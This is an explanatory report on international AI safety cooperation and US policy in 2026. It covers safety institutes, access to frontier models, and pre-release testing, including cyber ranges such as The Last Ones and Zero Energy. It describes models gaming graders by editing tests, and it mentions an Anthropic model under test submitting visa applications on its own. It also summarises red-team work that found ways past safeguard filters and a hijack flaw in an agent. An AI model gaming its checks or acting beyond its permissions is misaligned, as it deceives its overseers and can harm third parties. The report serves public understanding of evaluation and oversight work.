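# International Cooperation on AI Safety and Alignment Research and What It Means for the United States

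## What countries share when they cooperate on AI safety research

In international cooperation on AI safety research, governments and the researchers they pay work together to learn what advanced AI systems can do, how those systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. This cooperation took its present form in 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first global summit on the subject and set up a government body to test AI models. Other governments then set up similar bodies. They are generally called safety institutes, whatever their official titles. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, part of the Commerce Department, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

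Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most of them. British or Japanese researchers who want to study the strongest systems therefore have to study models built in another country.

### Alignment research and evaluation

Safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accidents or the system's own behaviour. AISI lists three lines of work on solutions: safeguards (such as filters that stop a model from helping an attacker), control (limiting the damage a model could do even if its aims were wrong) and alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend).

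A common alignment problem is that a model learns to game its grader. In part of its training, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Suppose the task is to repair faulty software, and the grader checks whether a set of tests passes. The model can earn full marks by repairing the fault, but also by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them and prints the expected answers. If the grader cannot tell these apart, training will reinforce the cheating along with the real repairs. To study this, a researcher might build tasks where cheating is possible but leaves traces, count how often the model cheats, change the grader or the training, and count again. A lower second count is hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped cheating or may have learned to cheat where the researcher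 does not look.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 attack steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI (2026), as CAISSI was then called, used The Last Ones to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, and the two most reliable American models had done so six and seven times.

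The test network has no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers built in for the attacker to find. CAISI and AISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gives it initial access and directs it to attack. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, rather than what the public versions allow. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

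### Why foreign research needs American consent

The leading American models are closed-weight. Their developers keep private the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Outsiders can use these models only through interfaces that the developers control. An ordinary paid account is enough for some research, but testers need the company's permission to study a model before its release or without its safeguards.

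Companies do not give every government access to their models. According to Tech Brew's *GPT for thee, Mythos for me*, AISI was able to test Mythos in spring 2026, a model that Anthropic had held back from public release as too dangerous, while apparently no government or company in the European Union had access to it. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to request access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that developers are reluctant to open their models to the office because it is a regulator.

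Since June 2026, the company's agreement has not always been enough to secure foreign access to a model. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let the US government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a major shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. RUSI reports that Anthropic cut off access for all its customers to avoid the difficulty of sorting them by nationality.

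The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. The department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A foreign institute planning a year of research on an American model therefore depends on both the developer and the US government for access, and the episode showed that the government's decision can change overnight, even for allies.

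### How far open-weight models trail

One way to avoid needing American consent is to use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best of these come from Chinese companies. They suit some safety research better than closed models do, because certain methods require examining the weights directly, and AISI uses them for that purpose. But they also carry a risk that closed models do not, because once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor the copies nor recall them.

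The other drawback is that open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of the July estimate come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it only matched the older Opus 4.5, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warns against projecting the trend forward, because the models GLM-5.2 caught up with are older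 than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had recorded.

Estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In April, the American testing centre estimated that the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Axios published that article after the release of Kimi K3, which had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

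The joint British and American test a week later placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 in cyber skills but significantly below the newest closed models. One part of the test asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained the ability to run any code, the worst outcome for a victim, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests, but they are a reason to distrust any single figure for "the gap", which depends heavily on the skill being tested.

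A lag of some months in open-weight models gives defenders time to repair systems before attackers can download the same abilities without safeguards. Foreign safety researchers can work on these models without asking anyone's permission, but the lag means they will see new behaviour months after the American developers do.

### The four things that countries share

Cooperating governments pass four things to one another:

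- Access to models: a developer agrees to connect a foreign institute's testers to its model, sometimes before release and sometimes with the safeguards off.
- Test methods: one institute publishes its tasks and scoring rules or hands them to another, or the two run a test together.
- Research money and findings: governments fund researchers through grants that can cross borders, and results travel as published papers or as confidential reports between institutes.
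- Warnings of incidents: one government sends another an incident alert, a warning about a serious event involving an AI model, through a contact point that both have agreed in advance.

American and British testers shared methods in the Kimi K3 test, using The Last Ones and reporting one set of results. Incident alerts are less developed, at least between rivals. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such alerts. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) suggests that the channel was still only a plan in mid-November.

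The idea of a public good, something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, helps explain why governments share some of these more readily than others. If a laboratory in London publishes a reliable way to catch models that exploit flaws in how they are graded, developers in California and Beijing can use it the next day without taking anything away from London. Each government then has some reason to wait for another to pay, so the research may get less money than it is worth to all of them together. Access to a closed model is not a public good, because its developer or the Commerce Department can grant it to one country and refuse it to another, and so can use it in bargaining.

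Research is dual use when it helps make AI safer but also helps make it more capable or more dangerous. Work to stop models from gaming their graders is a mild example, because a model that repairs software instead of faking the repair is safer and also sells better. Cyber evaluations are a more serious example. Testers can use a realistic practice network to measure how dangerous a model is, but the same network could be used to train a model to attack, so a government has to trust any partner it gives such a test to. Much safety research is both a public good and dual use, so there can be reasons to publish a paper and reasons to withhold it.

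### The summits and the American position

Four global summits have set the diplomatic background. The summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024 focused on safety, and the United States, under President Joe Biden, signed the joint declarations at both. The Seoul summit also helped prepare for the International Network, which links the safety institutes. Trump was in office by the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Dozens of countries signed the Paris statement, including China, France and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The United Kingdom cited national security and "global governance", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.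 The United States and China both signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, although TIME noted that China was nearly absent from the summit. The declaration had the support of 86 countries and two international organisations when it was released, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* later counted 91 signatories alongside the United States.

Signing the New Delhi declaration was a smaller change in American policy than it appears. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives, including one to pool AI research capabilities across countries. The day before the declaration's release, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings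 notes that in the same speech he called regulatory and other frameworks for AI a "necessity" and described the administration's work with Congress on a national one. The administration seems to object to rules set by an international body, which leaves room for technical work between institutes. Five months after the speech, the American centre and AISI published their joint test of Kimi K3.

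## The American testing centre and its foreign counterparts

The American centre that tested Kimi K3 with AISI has had three names in three years. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no dedicated statute. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, has also worked in this field, and it now decides which models count as dangerous enough for special review. Foreign institutes that want to work with the United States therefore deal with a small centre whose position within the government is changing.

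### The AI Safety Institute and its change to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute could publish guidance and ask developers for access to their models, but it could not order them to do anything. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki page, the institute started with $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 members. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK's AISI in the two governments' first joint evaluation.

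In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the centre inside NIST and gave it six tasks:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
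- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- compare the abilities of American and adversary systems, and track the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors, other vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
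- develop evaluation methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's response, MacKenzie read the change as the institute continuing its core mission under a new name. That is fair for the testing of American models, which still relied on voluntary agreements with developers. But the list of six tasks also gave the centre a role in competing with China and opposing foreign rules, including those of governments whose institutes it works with. None of the tasks mentions alignment, although the centre has done some related work, such as a study of models that cheat on evaluations.

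Lutnick's announcement included no new money. CIO Dive noted at the time that proposed cuts to NIST's budget and the departure of key staff had raised doubts about the agency's capacity.

### What changed when CAISI became CAISSI

The centre's 2026 name came from an executive order. Trump signed it on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies must use the new term, or "SI", in official communications. By mid-October the centre was appearing in the press as CAISSI.

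Renaming the centre changed very little in itself. The six tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI". The new text refers to NIST's organisations and staff in general, where the older one named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner.

Larger changes in 2026 had other causes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says that the centre has lost staff and has no permanent head. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The report puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year. If the wiki's figure for the first budget is right, funding has not increased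 since the centre opened, while the models it tests have become far more capable and it has taken on more tasks.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped appearing. NIST has since issued two guidance documents under the CAISSI name, however. One covers how to prepare for and respond to incidents during the training and evaluation of models. The other, a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers how to evaluate uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it. The centre therefore still publishes advice on method, but it seems to have stopped publishing assessments of individual models, which foreign institutes could compare with their own results. The assessments on NIST's pages from April to July 2026 were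 of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3.

The centre still depends on executive branch decisions, which a later secretary or president could reverse. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The bill is still at an early stage, and it would only permit spending, so Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

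### The June 2026 order on pre-release review

Under Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Most summaries describe the arrangement less precisely, as a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release.

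The 30 days therefore come before the partners' access, which itself comes before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The government's access could begin on 30 January, three months before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and public release.

The review applies only to a "covered frontier model", a category that depends on a model's cyber abilities. The order required several agencies to create a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides where the threshold lies and which models cross it. The secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security lead the work, with the NSA's director acting for War and the head of CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, acting for Homeland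 Security. They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials, but the order does not name CAISI.

Even that role for Commerce was added late. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a draft that the administration rejected in May. The draft left the Secretary of Commerce out of the consultation. It also allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, though some industry officials had wanted 14. Cameron traces the draft partly to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos.

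The order bars using its review provisions to create a mandatory licence or require government permission. Developers may still feel they have little choice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, which showed that the government had stronger tools than the voluntary review.

The classification may matter most to foreign institutes. The order allows agencies to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not mention allied governments. The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, so they have established ways to receive classified material from the NSA. Japan, South Korea, France, Singapore and Kenya are outside it and may have more difficulty obtaining such material. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified and easier to share,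 but under the order they no longer determine which models receive special review.

### The testing framework remains unpublished

The order also told the agencies to design the voluntary framework under which developers hand over their models. On 3 August, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration had settled the details. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests and, according to a separate report, also invited OpenAI and Google. The White House official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

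More than a month later, CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favours the large developers, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom have not.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.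 As of December 2026, the full framework appears to remain secret.

A foreign institute therefore cannot check from public documents whether its tests repeat the American ones, or whether a model that passed the American tests would also pass its own. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. These risks support keeping the tasks secret more than they support withholding the procedure, such as how long agencies keep a model, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result.

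### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the order on terminology, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, and the heads of AI companies signed a separate accord on superintelligence. He has described the accord as "morally binding", which implies that it has no legal force. The Associated Press called it a voluntary safety pact, under which Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". It also noted that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

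The administration then set up a task force to decide what should follow. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton, who leads the task force, oversees the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. Trump also made him the administration's "AI czar" to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the American lead.

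The force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. It told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

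On 15 October the force formally adopted its charter, which began a 120-day window to settle how the government should handle the technology. The window closes on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes three pieces of work:

- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord.
- Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).
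- The president's science advisers will report on AI risk in three areas: the security of computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael's reporting system may matter most for cooperation, because the United States can pass on an incident alert only if it has heard of the incident. The report's third area may also involve the government more in the behaviour of models, as distinct from their misuse, than CAISI's list of tasks does.

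### Reporting to the White House

CAISSI's staff now seem to answer partly to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy and had rejected "global governance of AI" in New Delhi. According to a Commerce official, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

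The Associated Press added in November, citing two unnamed former government officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to the agency's specific questions about the centre. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and both describe the centre reporting to the White House, though they differ on how formal the arrangement is.

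Critics told the Associated Press that politics could shape decisions on everything from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that the White House might soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the change could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A centre close to the president's advisers could get quicker answers from developers and other agencies, but foreign institutes would have more reason to ask whether its results were complete. Those institutes could check the results themselves if the centre resumed publishing its assessments.

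### Britain's AISI and the EU AI Office

AISI has no legal powers over developers either. It cannot compel a company to share a model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that giving it that power would require legislation. It depends on the companies' goodwill and, as a 17-day interruption of access in autumn 2026 showed, on the White House's tolerance.

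AISI has built its influence through technical work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and with attracting skilled researchers into government despite paying less than private companies. Its open-source evaluation software, Inspect, provides a standard way to test models, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access to models, and suggest that it could act as a neutral mediator on technical questions because neither AI superpower created it.

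The AI Office of the European Commission has the strongest legal powers of any body in the International Network. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose such a risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the office. The Commission can demand documents and carry out its own evaluation, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. If a developer refuses access or breaks other duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

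These enforcement powers took effect under the Act only on 2 August 2026, which helps explain why EU bodies could not insist on seeing Mythos in the spring. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so the office may hear of a model early. But most of the Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market, so the law is weakest when a company withholds a model, which is when outside testers most want access.

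### The institutes in Asia, Canada, France, Australia and Kenya

The other members of the International Network have smaller bodies, several of which are units within older organisations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the members as "government bodies" and lists ten: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also says that the American centre's goals for the group included promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence". China has a counterpart body outside the network.

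Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also handles cybersecurity. The institute has published guides to evaluating models and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on companies' cooperation and sets no fines. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is firmer than Japan's law and puts safety duties on developers of models above a computing threshold. The science ministry enforces the act, with technical help from the institute.

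Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute; the government had launched the centre in 2022 with S$50 million. France created a national institute in early 2025 to coordinate existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory. It has no separate legal structure. Australia announced an institute in late 2025 with A$29.9 million. Kenya joined the network in 2024 without a dedicated testing institute. It contributes knowledge of languages and uses of AI that the richer members' tests can easily miss.

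### The institutes compared

| Body | Budget, staff or host | Legal power over developers | Access to unreleased models | Particular strength | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI | US$10m a year; acting director | None; voluntary agreements | Voluntary; the June order gives the lead to other agencies | Closeness to developers; measurement standards | November 2026 |
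| United Kingdom: AISI | About US$80m a year; more than 100 technical staff | None | Voluntary; restored in October 2026 after a 17-day interruption | Cyber ranges, alignment and control research, Inspect | Budget 2026; staff 2025 |
| European Union: AI Office | More than 125 staff, within the Commission | Can demand information and access, restrict models and impose fines | Strongest once a model is on the EU market | Enforceable duties | Staff 2025; powers August 2026 |
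| Japan | Unit of the Information-technology Promotion Agency | None of its own | Depends on developers | Practical testing guides | 2024 |
| South Korea | Unit of a state-funded electronics laboratory | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Depends on developers | Link to a national safety law | 2024; law January 2026 |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | None | Depends on developers | Academic AI research | 2024 |
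| Singapore | S$50m for the host centre | None | Depends on developers | Testing in several languages | 2022 |
| France | Staff of existing public bodies | Relies on the EU's powers | Depends on developers | Cybersecurity and measurement | 2025 |
| Australia | A$29.9m to establish the institute | None | Depends on developers | Advice to existing regulators | 2025 |
| Kenya | Represented by its government | None | Depends on developers | Knowledge of African languages and uses | 2024 |

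Officials and commentators often call Britain's AISI the best-funded body of its kind, and the available figures support them. The Associated Press put CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which makes AISI's budget about $80 million a year. Canada's C$50 million covers five years, and Singapore's S$50 million and Australia's A$29.9 million also cover setting up and running a body over a period. In American dollars, each of these totals is smaller than AISI's budget for a single year.

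The comparison has two weaknesses. The EU AI Office has more staff than AISI has technical researchers, but many of its staff write or enforce rules, so neither its headcount nor its spending is a good measure of its testing. CAISI's budget also excludes what the NSA spends on the classified tests that Trump ordered in June, which the government does not publish. AISI is therefore much better funded than CAISI, but it may not be better funded than the whole American effort to test AI models, especially in cybersecurity.

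### Where foreign bodies add to American capacity

Foreign bodies add most where the American government has chosen to do little. Alignment and control are among AISI's main lines of research, while CAISSI's instructions concentrate on "demonstrable risks" from weapons and hacking. American companies do a great deal of alignment research, so the gap is mainly in work by government researchers who have no product to sell. The EU AI Office adds the legal power to demand answers from a developer that refuses to cooperate. The administration does not want that power for itself and has told CAISSI to resist burdensome foreign rules, so it may see the office as a hindrance. Even so, the serious incidents that developers must report to the office could reveal problems that a voluntary system would miss.

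Smaller institutes can contribute where local knowledge matters more than money. Safeguards that work in English may fail in Swahili or Korean, and an institute with native speakers can find these failures more cheaply than CAISI could.

The clearest overlap is in cyber evaluation. The American centre and AISI have both estimated how far Chinese open-weight models trail American ones, and both test whether models can break into networks. The NSA now has its own classified benchmark. Some of this repetition is useful, because estimates of the gap vary with the skill being tested, and a second estimate helps policymakers judge how far to trust the first. It is less useful for ten institutes to each build a basic set of tests from scratch, and shared software such as Inspect can prevent that.

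Nearly all the foreign bodies need American consent to study the strongest models, however much money they have. AISI has eight times CAISSI's budget and still lost early access for 17 days when the White House objected. The United States depends less on foreign bodies. American evaluators use British software, and the joint Kimi K3 test ran on a British cyber range. They could replace both, but CAISSI would have to pay for the work and the staff out of its $10 million budget.

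## Testing American models abroad before release

In pre-release testing, an outside body evaluates a model before it is generally available, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards, restrict who may use the model or delay the launch. Among foreign institutes, Britain's AISI has the longest record of testing American models this way. Developers give it access, though no British law requires them to. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked two developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The White House had dropped the request by mid-October.

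### How a test works

A test starts with an agreement between the developer and the institute. The American centre's August 2024 agreements cover major new models before and after release. AISI has its own arrangements, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The parties have published few of the detailed terms, so outsiders know the process mainly from what developers and institutes said after particular tests.

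The developer normally keeps the weights on its own servers and lets testers use the model through a private connection. It may offer one version with the planned safeguards, to show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, and another without them, to show what could happen if the safeguards failed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also gave testers prototypes of their safeguards and internal documents about them. These help testers work out why an attempt to get past the safeguards failed, which is often the quickest way to find one that works.

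Test results apply only to the version tested. In 2026 AISI tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of development) of Anthropic's Mythos. The earlier one completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later one did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later checkpoint also beat a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had beaten. Testers who see only an early version may therefore underestimate the released model.

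The time allowed for testing varies. American agencies can have up to 30 days under the June 2026 order. AISI ran its hardest cyber test on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI published the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, on 17 November. A typical run took 15 hours, so AISI must have carried out several of its twelve runs at once to finish in four days. Running tests at once works when computers can run and score them, but four days gives human experts little time to judge a model's advice on biology or to keep looking for a way past its safeguards.

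The two main kinds of test are capability tests, which measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking, biology and software development, and safeguard tests, which measure how hard it is to make the model help with something the developer has forbidden. A model with dangerous capabilities can still be safe to release if it does well on the safeguard tests and its safeguards also withstand attacks that nobody tried during testing.

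Testers send their detailed findings to the developer privately, because publishing a flaw before it is repaired would help attackers. The developer then decides what to fix and when to launch, and AISI cannot overrule those decisions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external attempts to get past the safeguards, followed by repairs. The company also reruns attacks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work, which catches old flaws that have come back but cannot rule out new ones.

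Publication comes last and is selective. AISI published its GPT-6.2 Astra results on 1 December, two weeks after the system card. Public accounts describe only a few of the dozens of vulnerabilities AISI has found in pre-release tests. Outsiders can therefore judge its methods better than how much its private reports have changed the models.

### The joint tests of 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding under which their AI safety institutes would develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise and explore staff exchanges. The institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and OpenAI's o1 in December. They assessed both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Both reports warned that the testers had limited time and resources. The models are now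 obsolete, but the tests showed that two governments could examine an unreleased commercial model together and publish their findings.

The work in 2025 led to specific fixes. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate a web browser for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the agent's session and acted as the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

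AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by improving the filters that screen requests and answers.

Anthropic let both institutes attack successive versions of the filters protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the institutes found several ways past them. After they found one flaw, Anthropic restructured its safeguards because fixing it alone would have left related flaws in place.

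The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to disclose. The accounts are still fairly good evidence that the testing was useful, because they identify the product, the danger and the fix, and a company has little to gain from inventing flaws in its own product.

### AISI's hardest network test

The models that AISI tests have since become far more capable. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its most difficult simulated network so far. Zero Energy represents the internal network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

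Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route, and it follows many standard defensive practices. The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and they had to work out everything else.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
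| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than the figures news coverage often led with, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, which come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Building the network is the expensive part of this kind of evaluation. Even at the median, all twelve successful runs together cost around $2,000.

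The comparison with earlier models suggests very fast progress. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier test. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. A pass-or-fail count can make gradual improvement look sudden, and AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. But AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier simulated networks.

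Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.
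- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

The lack of internet access and human guidance may also have held the models back. AISI thinks bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud services, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The next version of the test will have separate starting points outside and inside the network, which should show how much the configuration mistake mattered.

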